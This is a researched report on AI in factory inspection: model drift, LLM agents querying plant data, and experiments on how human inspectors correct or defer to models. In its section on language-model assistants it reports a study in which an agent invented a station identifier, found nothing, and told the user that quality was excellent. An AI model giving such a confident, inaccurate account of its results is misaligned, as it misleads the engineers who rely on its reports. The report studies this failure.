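Frequent retraining helped at Merck. Without it, some predictions missed by more than twice the width of the control range. After the supplier's move, retraining every five batches, or roughly every ten days, halved the moderately wrong predictions and cut the badly wrong ones by 25% to 30%. Retraining every 100 batches, an interval of more than six months, helped little.

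This depends on measuring finished batches promptly, which the circuit-board line does not do for boards the model passes. It also means the model in use is seldom the one somebody originally tested and approved. In regulated plants, correcting a model can take weeks or months of escalation, retraining and revalidation, according to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026). Quality engineers see the errors every day but have to rely on machine-learning engineers, who do not see them, to retrain the model.

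Someone must also decide how much drift is too much. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026), which draws on one company's polymer plants, found that a retraining rule suited to one plant can be too sensitive or too lenient at another with older equipment or different suppliers. CISA and its partners recommend that plants set minimum performance limits in advance and return to a system without AI when performance falls below them. For the circuit-board line, that could mean sending more boards to people until somebody repairs the model, but the plant can do this only if it still has enough trained inspectors.

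### Assistants that answer in sentences

When an inspection model drifts, engineers can still count and chart its scores. A language-model assistant's errors can be harder to notice because it produces explanations and instructions, and a wrong one can be as clearly written as a right one.

*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an example from a simulated factory at Siemens Digital Industries Software. Someone asked an agent, a language model that can run other programs, about quality problems at the bonding station, which had the worst record on the line that week. The agent searched the database for a station called "BOND-1", but the station's real identifier was S4. The search returned nothing, so the agent reported that no problems had occurred and quality was excellent.

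Across 72 such database requests, the model invented 43% of the identifiers. When Chethan restricted it to a list of the plant's real identifiers, it invented none. This fix is inexpensive for plants to adopt, but a model can still choose the wrong station from the list. Chethan tested one fairly small model, and most of the simulated factories had only six stations.

Newer models can be more reliable, but how someone connects them to the plant's software still matters. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on data from ultrasonic welding, which joins metal parts by vibration. Existing classifiers had judged the condition of the welding tool and the metal surface for each weld. The agents had to retrieve these judgements and answer questions such as which of eight welds had the most worn tool.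 The researchers graded each answer against the result of a short script.

Three Claude models from Anthropic answered all 54 of their questions correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an older model, answered seven of 18 correctly. The researchers then repeated most of the questions while recording every step, and traced all 15 failures to the way the agents had gathered or combined correct data. GPT-4.1 often loaded all eight welds at once, although the software kept only the last one in memory. It then gave the first weld on the list as its answer, which a technician would have had no reason to doubt.

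GPT-4.1 answered 25 of 60 questions correctly at first, and all 60 after the researchers changed one setting so that it could make only one request at a time. An integrator or AI supplier would normally choose that setting, and the technician who acts on the answer may not know the setting exists.

The researchers checked only whether the agent had used the classifiers' output properly, so an answer marked correct in this test could still be wrong about the weld. The classifier for the welding tool was 92% accurate on surface conditions absent from its training data, but the classifier for the metal surface was only 57% accurate on unfamiliar tool conditions. The researchers recommend logging every request an agent makes and every value it receives, which lets an investigator tell whether an error came from the classifier or the agent. Companies that host language models also change them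 over time, so a plant that tested its assistant in July may be using a different model by October.

Models may handle unusual situations less well than routine ones. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was right in every case that followed a standard procedure but in only 41% of unexpected ones. Additional training on the task raised its overall score to 100% on the study's 100 test cases. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) reports that agents have already changed settings at a working plant through a safety layer. CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

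Agents can also build the models that predict wear and breakdowns. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, gave agents two hours to build a predictor from the data of some machines, then tested it on machines or operating conditions that were not in that data. Across 24 data sets, the predictors built by the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, had an average of 43% less error than a simple baseline and beat most of the published methods that the researchers tried. But nearly one in ten of its predictors was worse than the baseline. For two smaller models that a plant could run on its own computers, the share was about 30%. An engineer who receives such a predictor therefore needs to test it on machines whose data the agent did not have, however convincing the agent's description of it is.

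### A system that checks its own proposals

Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture*, designed a system to prevent some of these errors. It helps engineers correct the path of a cutting tool when machined parts deviate from their design. The work is split among four agents:

- A central agent interprets the engineer's request and passes it on.
- An analysis agent chooses which calculations to run, but fixed programs must produce every important number.
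- A knowledge agent looks up machining rules in a database built from four technical papers.
- A critic checks the proposal before the engineer receives it.

The critic checks that the proposal answers the question, that every number comes from a recorded calculation and that every rule has a source. It also compares the proposed correction with physical limits, such as the largest change allowed in the tool's position. It can accept the proposal, send it back for revision or refer it to a person. After a set number of failed attempts, the critic must refer the proposal to a person. An engineer approves the result before it goes into the machining software. The engineer can also overrule the critic, and the system records that decision.

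The researchers machined 16 titanium rotor blades, measured each at 30 points, and wrote 75 questions about the results. They tested six openly available language models on these questions, both within the four-agent system and alone with the same programs. Alone, the stronger models did well when a question needed one calculation but often failed when one calculation depended on another. On questions with two linked calculations, models chose and ordered the steps correctly up to 87.5 percentage points more often in the four-agent system than alone.

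To test the critic, the researchers removed some of the information about which programs a question required. They scored the choice of programs from 0 to 1, with deductions for missing and unnecessary ones. The average score was 0.29 without the critic and 0.67 with it. The critic led to a full recovery in 61% of the cases with missing information, and at least one problem remained in the rest. Access to the database of machining rules raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 47% to 57%, which is still far too low for an engineer to accept the answers unchecked.

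In simulation, the proposed corrections reduced the predicted deviation from around a hundredth of an inch to about a thousandth over most of the blade. The researchers do not claim to have corrected a real blade. The engineer who approves such a proposal can trace each number to the program that produced it, but the record cannot show whether the simulation matches the machine on the shop floor. The critic's limits also come from people and papers, and if someone has set the largest allowed correction too high, the critic will accept a harmful proposal.

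## Do people catch the model's mistakes?

A plant that puts a human in the loop expects that person to correct the model when it is wrong and follow it when it is right. People can fail through overreliance, which means following wrong advice when they could have found the error, or through wrongful override, which means acting against correct advice. Reducing one kind of failure can increase the other. If a manager urges inspectors to question the model more often, the inspectors may catch more of its mistakes but also overrule it more often when it is right.

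### An experiment with one shift at Siemens

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, measured both kinds of error at a Siemens electronics factory in Zug, Switzerland. In June and July 2021, 56 people from one shift took part, including production workers, quality engineers and team leaders. The results leave out six who ran out of time, one who approved every board and one who scored far below the rest. The remaining 48 averaged almost 14 years of experience. Each judged the same 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, for 9,600 judgements in all.

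A model gave every image a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could make mistakes, but not how often. They randomly assigned 22 of the 48 workers to see only the score. The other 26 also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the areas where a board differs most from good ones. All the workers could compare the board with a picture of a faultless one. They had about ten seconds per image and typically took five.

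The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards a worker approves and the share of defective boards the worker rejects.

| | Workers with the bare score | Workers with score and heatmap | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Detection rate | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Good boards wrongly rejected | 4.8% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
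| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

Workers who saw only the score did worse than the model alone. They reached 88.6% by combining the score with their own judgement, but would have reached 95.6% by rejecting every board that scored below 90 and approving the rest.

The model was wrong on five of the 200 images, flagging three good boards and missing two defective ones. The average worker who saw only the model's score corrected about four of these errors but also overruled correct advice on about 13 other boards, so about three out of four overrides were mistakes. Overreliance was a smaller problem, since the average worker followed wrong advice on less than one board.

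With the heatmap, the average worker corrected nearly all five errors and wrongly overruled the model about three times. Of the 26 workers in this group, 19 beat the model. As a group, though, they found no larger share of the defects than the model did alone. They did better because they rejected fewer good boards.

The experiment was small. The 95% confidence interval for the heatmap's effect on balanced accuracy runs from 3 to 12 percentage points, and the figures for wrong advice come from only five images. Five of the six people who ran out of time saw only the score, but the effect was about as large when the researchers included all the excluded workers. Siemens provided some of the funding. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment in another factory.

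The factory study also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the bare score helped or hurt the workers. Senoner and colleagues did include such a group when they gave the same task to 430 people online with no experience of the work. Balanced accuracy was 72.4% without AI, 81.4% with the bare score and 87.6% with the heatmap. Even with the heatmap, people did worse than the model alone. So a plant that compares its inspectors with and without the tool could see a real improvement and not notice that the model would have done better alone.

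### The same error rates on the circuit-board line

The model on the circuit-board line has about the same error rates as the one at Siemens. The results below assume that people judge all 10,000 boards a day as accurately as the workers in the experiment did. As before, a wrongly rejected board costs €5 and a missed defect costs €500.

| Who decides | Defective boards missed | Good boards wrongly rejected | Daily cost of errors |
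|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with the bare score | 18 | 475 | about €11,400 |
| Workers with score and heatmap | 7 | 40 | about €3,700 |
| Model alone | 7 | 168 | about €4,300 |

With the heatmap, people would save the plant about €640 a day compared with the model alone. At five seconds a board, checking would take them almost 14 hours a day, so their wages could use up most of the saving or even exceed it.

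On the line described so far, the inspector sees only the 261 flagged boards. This takes much less time than checking every board, but it can't reduce the number of missed defects. Clearing all 168 wrongly flagged boards would save €840, while clearing just two defective ones would cost €1,000. An inspector who recognises 85% of defects, as the weapons inspectors in See's study did, would clear 14 defective boards. At these costs, scrapping every flagged board would be cheaper than having that inspector check them.

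The calculation changes if a good board is expensive or a later test catches most defects. The inspector could also be worth keeping if the plant lowers the flagging threshold.

### Rare defects are easier to miss

In the Siemens experiment, 14% of the boards were defective, which the researchers acknowledge is more than their workers would normally see. On the circuit-board line, 1% are defective. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) describes the best-known experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of targets when the target appeared in half of the pictures, 16% when it appeared in a tenth, and 30% when it appeared in one in a hundred.

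Even experienced screeners miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (2013), when 1% of cases had cancer, breast-screening readers missed cancers that readers found when half of the cases had it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites similar results for airport security staff.

In Wolfe's experiment, the miss rate nearly doubled when prevalence fell from 10% to 1%. If the same happened to the workers who saw only the score, they would miss about 34 of the 100 defective boards a day instead of 18. They would probably also reject fewer than 475 good boards, because people become more reluctant to report a target when it is rare. This is a rough guess, since the people in Wolfe's experiment had no AI help and were not inspecting circuit boards.

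The model also changes how often the inspector sees defects. Of the boards the model flags, 36% are defective, so rarity should cause little trouble there. Only about one in 1,400 of the boards it passes is defective, so an inspector who checks 200 of them at random each day will come across only about one defect a week. The earlier calculation assumed an 85% chance that the inspector would recognise that defect, which is probably too optimistic. If the inspector misses it, people at the plant will think the model works better than it does.

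The effect is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017), Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only remedy that helped was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting known cancers into the workload did not improve detection over double screening.

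*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports two more remedies, although a plant that kept giving its inspectors false feedback would probably lose their trust. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled earlier experiments on feedback. Factories have one advantage over hospitals here, because they can keep a box of boards with known defects. An inspector could start each random check with 20 of them and see the right answers straight away. The plant would have to test whether this works on a real line.

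### When the highlight is in the wrong place

The Siemens heatmap came from a model that was rarely wrong. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) studied what happens when a highlight misleads people. In each of two experiments, 30 volunteers looked at pictures of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars and had five seconds to decide whether any bar was faulty.

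Before each picture, a simulated AI reported the chocolate as faulty or okay. In half of the AI trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault. The researchers placed the boxes by hand to control the errors. In a tenth of the pictures, the AI correctly reported a fault, but the box marked an intact bar instead.

The second experiment used only small fractures, the hardest fault to see. The table gives the share of wrong decisions.

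| What the AI did | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a fault and marked it correctly | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Reported a fault but marked the wrong bar | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed a fault, so there was no box | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Reported a fault in a good mould | 9.5% | 6.7% |

The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. Overall, the boxes cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%, and people decided in 2.2 seconds instead of 3.4. The first experiment, which included easier faults, showed the same pattern with smaller effects.

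Eye tracking helps explain the harm. When the box was in the wrong place, people spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They looked at the real fault in 54% of these pictures, down from 75%. Many seem to have checked the box, seen an intact bar and concluded that the whole mould was fine. The same shortcut helped when the AI raised a false alarm, because people could dismiss it a second faster without making more mistakes. People varied widely in how long they kept searching.

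These figures imply that the boxes would help people find more of the faults the AI had reported, as long as fewer than about 55% of the boxes on those faults were misplaced. People might stop trusting the boxes well before that point, so the exact number means little. But the estimate does suggest that even quite unreliable highlights can reduce the total number of errors.

The total can hide a serious problem, though. Suppose a heatmap works well for missing components but, for cracked ones, always highlights a shiny connector nearby. Inspectors would then find more defects overall but fewer cracks, and a plant that measured only the average effect would approve the heatmap.

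The volunteers were not factory inspectors, and two thirds of the moulds they saw were faulty. On a real line, where faults are rare, people might give up searching even sooner.

### Why explanations help in some tasks and not in others

The Siemens and chocolate experiments are two of many. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of highlights on images, all published before the Siemens results. Of the 47 that compared highlights with no highlights, 55% found a benefit, 30% found a harm and 70% found no effect. These figures add up to more than 100% because one study could find, for example, a benefit for some images and no effect for others. Most of the studies tested ordinary people on everyday pictures, and only about 9% tested experts in the images' subject.

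The results depended heavily on the task. Highlights helped people classify images, as an inspector does, only when the AI was right, and helped them judge the AI mostly when it was wrong. A process engineer might use heatmaps to discover that a model is reacting to a printed label and ignoring the solder, and the review found the most consistent benefits in this kind of work. There is weaker evidence that heatmaps help an inspector who has five seconds to judge one board.

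A highlight shows where the model found something but not how it assessed it. That is enough if the hard part is finding the spot. The defects at Siemens were missing, wrong or faulty components on boards that should all look the same, so a worker could compare the highlighted area with the reference picture and often tell whether there was a defect. With a dull solder joint, the inspector can already see the joint and has to decide whether it is too dull. A highlight doesn't help with that decision, although it may make the inspector more inclined to reject the board.

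Senoner and colleagues also tested 113 radiologists in the United States in early 2024, and the results fit this account. Healthy lungs vary from person to person, so no reference picture can show what a given patient's X-ray should look like. With a heatmap, the radiologists followed right advice more often (82.1%, compared with 72.4% with the score alone) but overruled wrong advice less often (50.8%, compared with 57.7%). Their balanced accuracy still rose from 79.1% to 83.8%. The heatmap seems to have increased overreliance, which it did not do at Siemens.

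The heatmap may also help explain the good result at Siemens. The model's score reduced the comparison of a whole image to one number, while the heatmap showed the comparison area by area. A small defect could perhaps stand out on the heatmap even if the overall score stayed above 90. Workers could then catch the model's misses using information that the score had lost, which many other models would not give them.

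Better design does not remove the risk. Müller and colleagues summarise 30 years of research on visual cues in fields such as mammography and baggage screening. The most effective cues also caused the most harm when they were wrong. For instance, compared with a broken circle, a closed circle around a suspected tumour made people better at finding tumours inside it but worse at finding tumours outside it.

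Haag (2025), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, combined the results of earlier experiments on classification. People did better with AI support that included explanations, but the explanations were not the main reason. Similarly, in the online version of the Siemens task, the score alone added nine percentage points to people's balanced accuracy, and the heatmap added another six. Haag also found that the measured effect of explanations varied with the studies' risk of bias. A plant should therefore be cautious about a supplier's claim that a heatmap will keep its inspectors alert until it has tested the heatmap on its own defects, including some the model gets wrong.

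### Alarms, instructions and overrides

An inspector judges one picture at a time, but a control room operator has to work out what is going wrong while the process keeps running, and the right decision can come too late. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Managing the unexpected*, using a simulated formaldehyde plant. Their 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, dealt with three equipment failures using different kinds of support, which for one group included AI advice.

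In one failure, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank stopped working, and the operator had to notice the alarm, switch a nitrogen valve to manual and set it to the right value. In the hardest failure, a cooling fault set off many alarms, and the operator had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, the time a colleague in the field was expected to need to fix the cooling. An operator who accepts good advice can still fail by acting slowly or setting the valve too high, and counting how often people follow the AI would miss such errors.

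The researchers used the simulator's logs to measure how quickly people reacted, how many alarms they silenced and how many procedures they opened. Some of these measures helped to predict whether a person would bring the simulated plant back under control. Companies record similar actions in their plants' data historians but rarely analyse them, according to Amazu and colleagues. Doing so might reveal that an operator was overloaded before anything went wrong. The records may need work first, since one gas company had logged its data in a way that made such measures hard to extract.

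Amazu and colleagues also point out that when software does most of the work, operators spend long periods just watching. If the software then fails, they have to take over at the most difficult moment, with little recent sense of what the process has been doing. More automation can make this problem worse. A plant may count these operators as its safeguard even though their job gives them little chance to act as one.

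Senoner and colleagues cite two field experiments on how workers outside factories treat instructions from algorithms. Sun and colleagues (2022) studied warehouse packers who departed from the software's packing instructions, some because they had information the software lacked and others because the instructions were hard to carry out. Kawaguchi (2021) tried to make workers in a retail business more willing to follow an algorithm by letting them feed their own forecasts into it.

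A manager needs to respond differently to each of the packers' reasons for overriding the software. If the software lacks information, the plant can supply it, and if the advice is impractical, somebody needs to change it. At Siemens, though, most overrides by workers who saw only the model's score were wrong. A plant can't distinguish these cases by counting overrides, so it has to record why people overrode the model and find out later who was right. Finding out is fairly easy with a circuit board, which can go through an electrical test, but much harder with a maintenance forecast.

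### What a person needs to do better than the model

Suppose a share *a* of the model's advice is right. A person overrules wrong advice at a rate *w* and right advice at a rate *r*. The person reduces the total number of errors only if

(1 − *a*) × *w* > *a* × *r*.

The left side is the share of decisions that the person corrects, and the right side is the share that the person spoils by overriding a correct model. At Siemens, the model was right on 97.5% of the images. Workers who saw only the model's score corrected 2.2% of the decisions and spoiled 6.3%. Workers who saw the heatmap corrected 2.4% and spoiled 1.4%.

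If the model had been right 99% of the time, the same workers with the heatmap would have corrected 1.0% of the decisions but wrongly overridden 1.4%, and the plant would have had fewer errors without them. The more accurate a model is, the fewer wrongful overrides people can make before they add more errors than they remove. The formula gives every error the same weight, so a plant where missed defects matter most should count those separately. It also leaves out any decline in the model's accuracy, and noticing that decline may be worth more than any single correction.

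More time can help if people use it to learn something new. An inspector could spend a minute on each of the 261 flagged boards in under four and a half hours. But making people slow down did not help them find rare targets, so looking at the same picture for another 55 seconds may achieve little. The inspector could instead use the minute to put the board under a microscope, tilt it in the light or run an electrical test.

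People are also most likely to improve on the model when they have information the model doesn't have. An inspector who has heard that the plant switched to a new solder alloy yesterday has a good reason to overrule a model that is suddenly rejecting dull joints. Knowing how often the model is right about each kind of defect should also help. The Siemens workers did not know this, which may be one reason those who were given only a score overruled the model so often.

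Inspectors who work with the model get less practice at finding defects. They used to search whole boards, but now they mostly judge flagged ones, and with a heatmap they don't have to search those either. They still decide every day whether suspicious joints are acceptable, but they get very little practice at finding one without help. They would need that skill for the random checks, and for every board if the plant had to switch the model off.

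There is little evidence that inspectors lose this skill. For *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling* (2025), Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues held workshops and interviews with manufacturers and technology providers over two years. They warn that workers may gradually lose the ability to question the AI's decisions and diagnose problems, but they did not measure this. The case study of skill erosion they cite, by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023), took place in an accounting firm.

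A plant can measure the loss in its own inspectors. Before it introduces the model, it can have them judge a few hundred boards whose condition it knows. It can then repeat the test every few months, with different boards and without the model. If the detection rate falls, the inspectors need training or regular shifts without the model. Highlights could be useful in the training, since Müller's review found that they consistently helped people learn to tell similar categories apart, and the benefit remained in a later test.

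## How much of the decision is the human's?

A plant's records may show that an inspector approved a board but not how much difference the inspector made. Douer and Meyer (2018) developed a measure of that difference in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They compare how uncertain the outcome is before and after the automation's output is known, and attribute the remaining uncertainty to the human.

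They measure uncertainty as entropy, a quantity from information theory. If the possible results have probabilities *p*, the entropy is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. If a plant accepts 99% of its boards, the decision to accept or reject has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, because a guess of "accept" is nearly always right.

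Let Y be the automation's output and Z the action that follows. H(Z) is the uncertainty for somebody who knows only how often the plant takes each action. H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty left once that person also sees the automation's output. The human share is

H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

The human's share is 0 if the output always determines the action, and 1 if the action doesn't depend on the output. In the general form, Y covers everything the automation has measured, inferred and selected, but for a model that only flags boards, Y is just the flag. Douer and Meyer can attribute the remaining uncertainty to the person because they assume that nothing else inside the system is random. On a real line, their measure would also count the randomness from a gate that sometimes jams as human influence.

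### Two inspectors on the circuit-board line

The model flags 261 of 10,000 boards a day. Suppose one inspector reverses the model's output at random on 5% of all boards. The chance of the opposite action is then 5% whether or not the model flags a board, so H(Z|Y) is 0.286 bits. The inspector rejects 248 flagged boards and 487 unflagged ones, which is 7.35% of the total, so H(Z) is 0.379 bits. The human share is 0.286 / 0.379, or about 0.76.

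A second inspector examines only the boards the model flags and clears 60% of them. The model's output determines the decision for the other 9,739 boards. For the 261 flagged boards, the uncertainty left in the decision is 0.971 bits, which averages 0.0253 bits over all 10,000 boards. The inspector rejects about 104 boards, so the total uncertainty in the decision, H(Z), is 0.0837 bits. The inspector's share is 0.0253/0.0837, or about 0.30.

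Reversing 5% of the decisions gives this inspector three quarters of the influence because the model rarely flags anything. About two thirds of the boards the inspector rejects are ones the model had passed, so the model's output is a poor guide to which boards are scrapped.

Of the two inspectors, the one with the larger share of the decision is also much worse. The same calculation for other inspectors shows that this share depends little on care or skill.

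| What the inspector does | Human share | Effect in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses the model at random on 5% of boards | 0.76 | Corrects about 9 errors and adds about 491 |
| Clears 60% of flagged boards at random | 0.30 | Clears 101 good boards and 56 defective ones |
| Clears the same number, all of them good | 0.30 | Clears 157 good boards and no defective ones |
| Approves every flag without looking | 0 | Leaves all the model's errors in place |
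| Does the opposite of the model on every board | 0 | Turns nearly every decision into an error |

The last inspector gets 0 because anyone who knew the model's output could predict the outcome perfectly. A plant can use the measure to tell whether its inspectors affect the outcome, but it needs error rates to tell whether they improve it.

### Calculated, observed and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the measure on 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who played quality inspectors. Each "part" was a rectangle on a screen. Defective parts tended to be longer than good ones, but the lengths overlapped, and half the students had a harder version of the task with more overlap. An automatic system classified each part and showed the result as a red or green signal. Every student judged 100 parts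 with a weaker system, which caught 69% of the defects and wrongly flagged 31% of the good parts, and 100 with a better one, which caught 87% and wrongly flagged 13%.

The researchers calculated the share a perfectly rational person would have, then worked out the actual share from the students' choices. They also asked the students to rate their own contribution from 1 to 7.

| Task | System | Calculated share | Observed share | Felt contribution |
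|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weaker | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Better | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Weaker | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Better | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The four situations ranked in the same order by the students' feelings as by the students' actual influence. But further analysis suggested that these feelings depended more on how good the students thought the system was than on how much they had really done.

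The large gap is in the second row. Students who were poor at the task and had a good system relied on it far too little, and they told good parts from bad less well than the system did alone. The Siemens workers who saw only a score made the same mistake. In both cases the extra human influence made the results worse.

In a second experiment, 30 students did the hard task with two systems that were equally good at telling good parts from defective ones. The first used a threshold that suited the students' costs. The second caught 99.6% of defects but flagged 65% of good parts. The calculated human share of the decision was 12% with the first system and 73% with the second, and the observed shares were 43% and 85%. So the engineer who sets the threshold also affects how much of the decision is left to the inspector, even if the inspector's job description stays the same.

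The participants were mostly engineering students who were told after each part whether they had been right, and 40% of the parts were defective. Inspectors on a real line seldom get such feedback, so their sense of their own influence may be less accurate.

### A dairy worker with a share of zero

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the measure at a cheese factory in Israel. When a milk tank is empty, a sensor alerts the control room, and the operator presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors short-circuits and reports a full tank as empty. If the operator trusts that alert and presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk.

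The alerts are right 99.975% of the time. Operators estimated that, nine times out of ten, they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty. When an operator thinks a tank still holds milk despite an alert, there is still a 99.8% chance that it is empty. If the alert is right, climbing up to look delays production by 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels. Flushing a full tank costs about 5,040 shekels. For a doubtful operator, the expected cost is therefore about 748 shekels for an unnecessary check and about 11 for a mistaken flush. The cheapest policy is to follow every alert, which gives the operator no share of the decision.

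The researchers then described a case to five employees, each in a different role. On a busy morning, an operator had flushed a tank that the shift supervisor had filled half an hour earlier, causing a loss of 10,000 shekels. Of the five employees, the operator thought the operator in the case had little responsibility. The supervisor, quality manager and finance chief held the operator in the case fully responsible, and a production worker largely agreed. When the loss was 2,000 shekels and the alert had come at a more plausible time, the supervisor, quality manager and finance chief held the operator only partly responsible.

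The researchers acknowledge that five answers are only anecdotal evidence. They see in them a tendency for people to hold others more responsible than themselves, and write that their laboratory study found the same tendency. But in the final text of that study, students rated another person's responsibility about the same as their own.

The supervisor also had a point, because the operator could have called to ask about the tank with almost no effort. The calculation leaves out that option and includes only flushing the tank or climbing up to look. It also averages over thousands of alerts, most of them unremarkable, while the supervisor was judging one alert for a tank that a colleague had just filled. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their measure does not assess responsibility for a single past event.

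### Who could have stopped one faulty board?

Investigators of a single event usually ask whether it would have happened if someone had acted otherwise. But several people may have contributed, so that changing one person's action would have made no difference. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, defines *N* as the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for a party's action to be decisive. That party's degree of responsibility is then 1 / (*N* + 1), or 0 if it did not contribute at all.

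Their example is an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters was decisive and has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have had to change before any one vote was decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. People seem to reason in a similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments in which this formula predicted better than two simpler models how people assigned responsibility within groups.

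Now suppose a board with a cracked joint reaches a customer. Inspectors had wrongly labelled boards with similar cracks as good, so the model gave this one a 0.5% chance of being defective. With correct labels it would have given 3%. The process engineer had set the threshold at 5% when, given the plant's costs, it should have been 1%. Either mistake alone would have let the board through. A random check of passed boards then picked it up, but a hurried inspector cleared it. An unhurried inspector would have seen the crack. If the model had flagged the board, a highlight on the crack would have made even a hurried inspector reject it.

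| What went wrong | Would correcting it alone have stopped the board? | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried inspection | Yes | 1 |
| Bad label | Only if the threshold had also been right | 1/2 |
| Badly set threshold | Only if the label had also been right | 1/2 |

The degrees add up to 2, so they are not percentages for dividing the cost. Awkwardly, the labeller and the engineer each have a lower degree because the other also made a mistake, while the inspector gets no such reduction.

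Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, using what a party knew before acting. A party's degree of blame is its degree of responsibility averaged over the situations it considered possible. If one rifle in a firing squad of ten holds a live bullet and no marksman knows which, the marksman who fires it is fully responsible for the death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

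As far as the inspector knows, only about one in 1,400 passed boards on the circuit-board line is defective, so the inspector's degree of blame for hurrying over this particular board is tiny. The engineer's threshold applied to every board, and the engineer could have calculated beforehand that it would let defects through week after week. If the engineer did not know the cost of a missed defect, the engineer's blame depends on whether they should have known it. Chockler and Halpern note that lawyers argue over whether to judge people by what they knew or by what they should have known, and their formula gives a different answer for each.

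The result also depends on which facts the investigator includes. Halpern (2014) points out in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that a model of a patient's lung cancer that leaves out smoking can never identify smoking as a cause. If the shift plan allowed three seconds for each board, the inspector's hurry was still a cause, but the production manager chose that pace. An investigator who looks only at the inspector's clicks will not discover this.

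Some researchers want to divide responsibility into shares that add up to one. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that adds the parties one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the difference each one makes. In its simplest form, the method assigns two thirds of the responsibility for the cracked board to the inspector and one sixth each to the labeller and the engineer. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object that such methods assign blame to whoever contributes most to a task and don't account for what a reliable AI system ought to have done.

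Under their own rule, responsibility depends on whether the AI flagged the case for human help. If it didn't and the result is wrong, responsibility lies with the AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism, even if a person working alone would have made the same mistake. On the circuit-board line, the designer would be the engineer who set the threshold and perhaps the integrator who installed it. The responsibility assigned to the AI is harder to apply, because a model cannot explain its decision to a customer or change how the plant works.

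### Fewer options, less felt responsibility

Causing an outcome and understanding the situation are also the two conditions philosophers commonly set for moral responsibility. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how people's sense of both changes when software narrows their options.

The experiment had 280 participants, recruited online, and the analysis covered 274 of them. Each person watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone. In every video the drone got into difficulty, and the person had seven seconds to choose an action. The screen always listed six actions, but a simulated AI greyed out any it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the person's group. Participants could also reject all the actions. In the last video the drone crashed regardless of what they chose. Participants then rated statements such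 as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

People with a single option felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups, and the overall difference between groups was large (H = 98.87 on a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares ranks; *p* < 0.001). They also differed from the other groups in how much they felt they had caused the crash and how well they felt they had understood it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six options.

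The single-option group also made more correct decisions and made them faster. This is unsurprising, since the AI always left the correct action available in the first nine videos. People with two options did no better than people with six. At least in this experiment, the plant's dilemma is real, because restricting the options improved decisions only when it removed the choice.

Being able to refuse did little to make people feel responsible again. They rejected every action in fewer than 2% of cases, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. A maintenance tool that offers one repair and an "approve" button puts a technician in much the same position. Adding a second, obviously bad option might make the technician feel more responsible, but Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices, which give people no real control.

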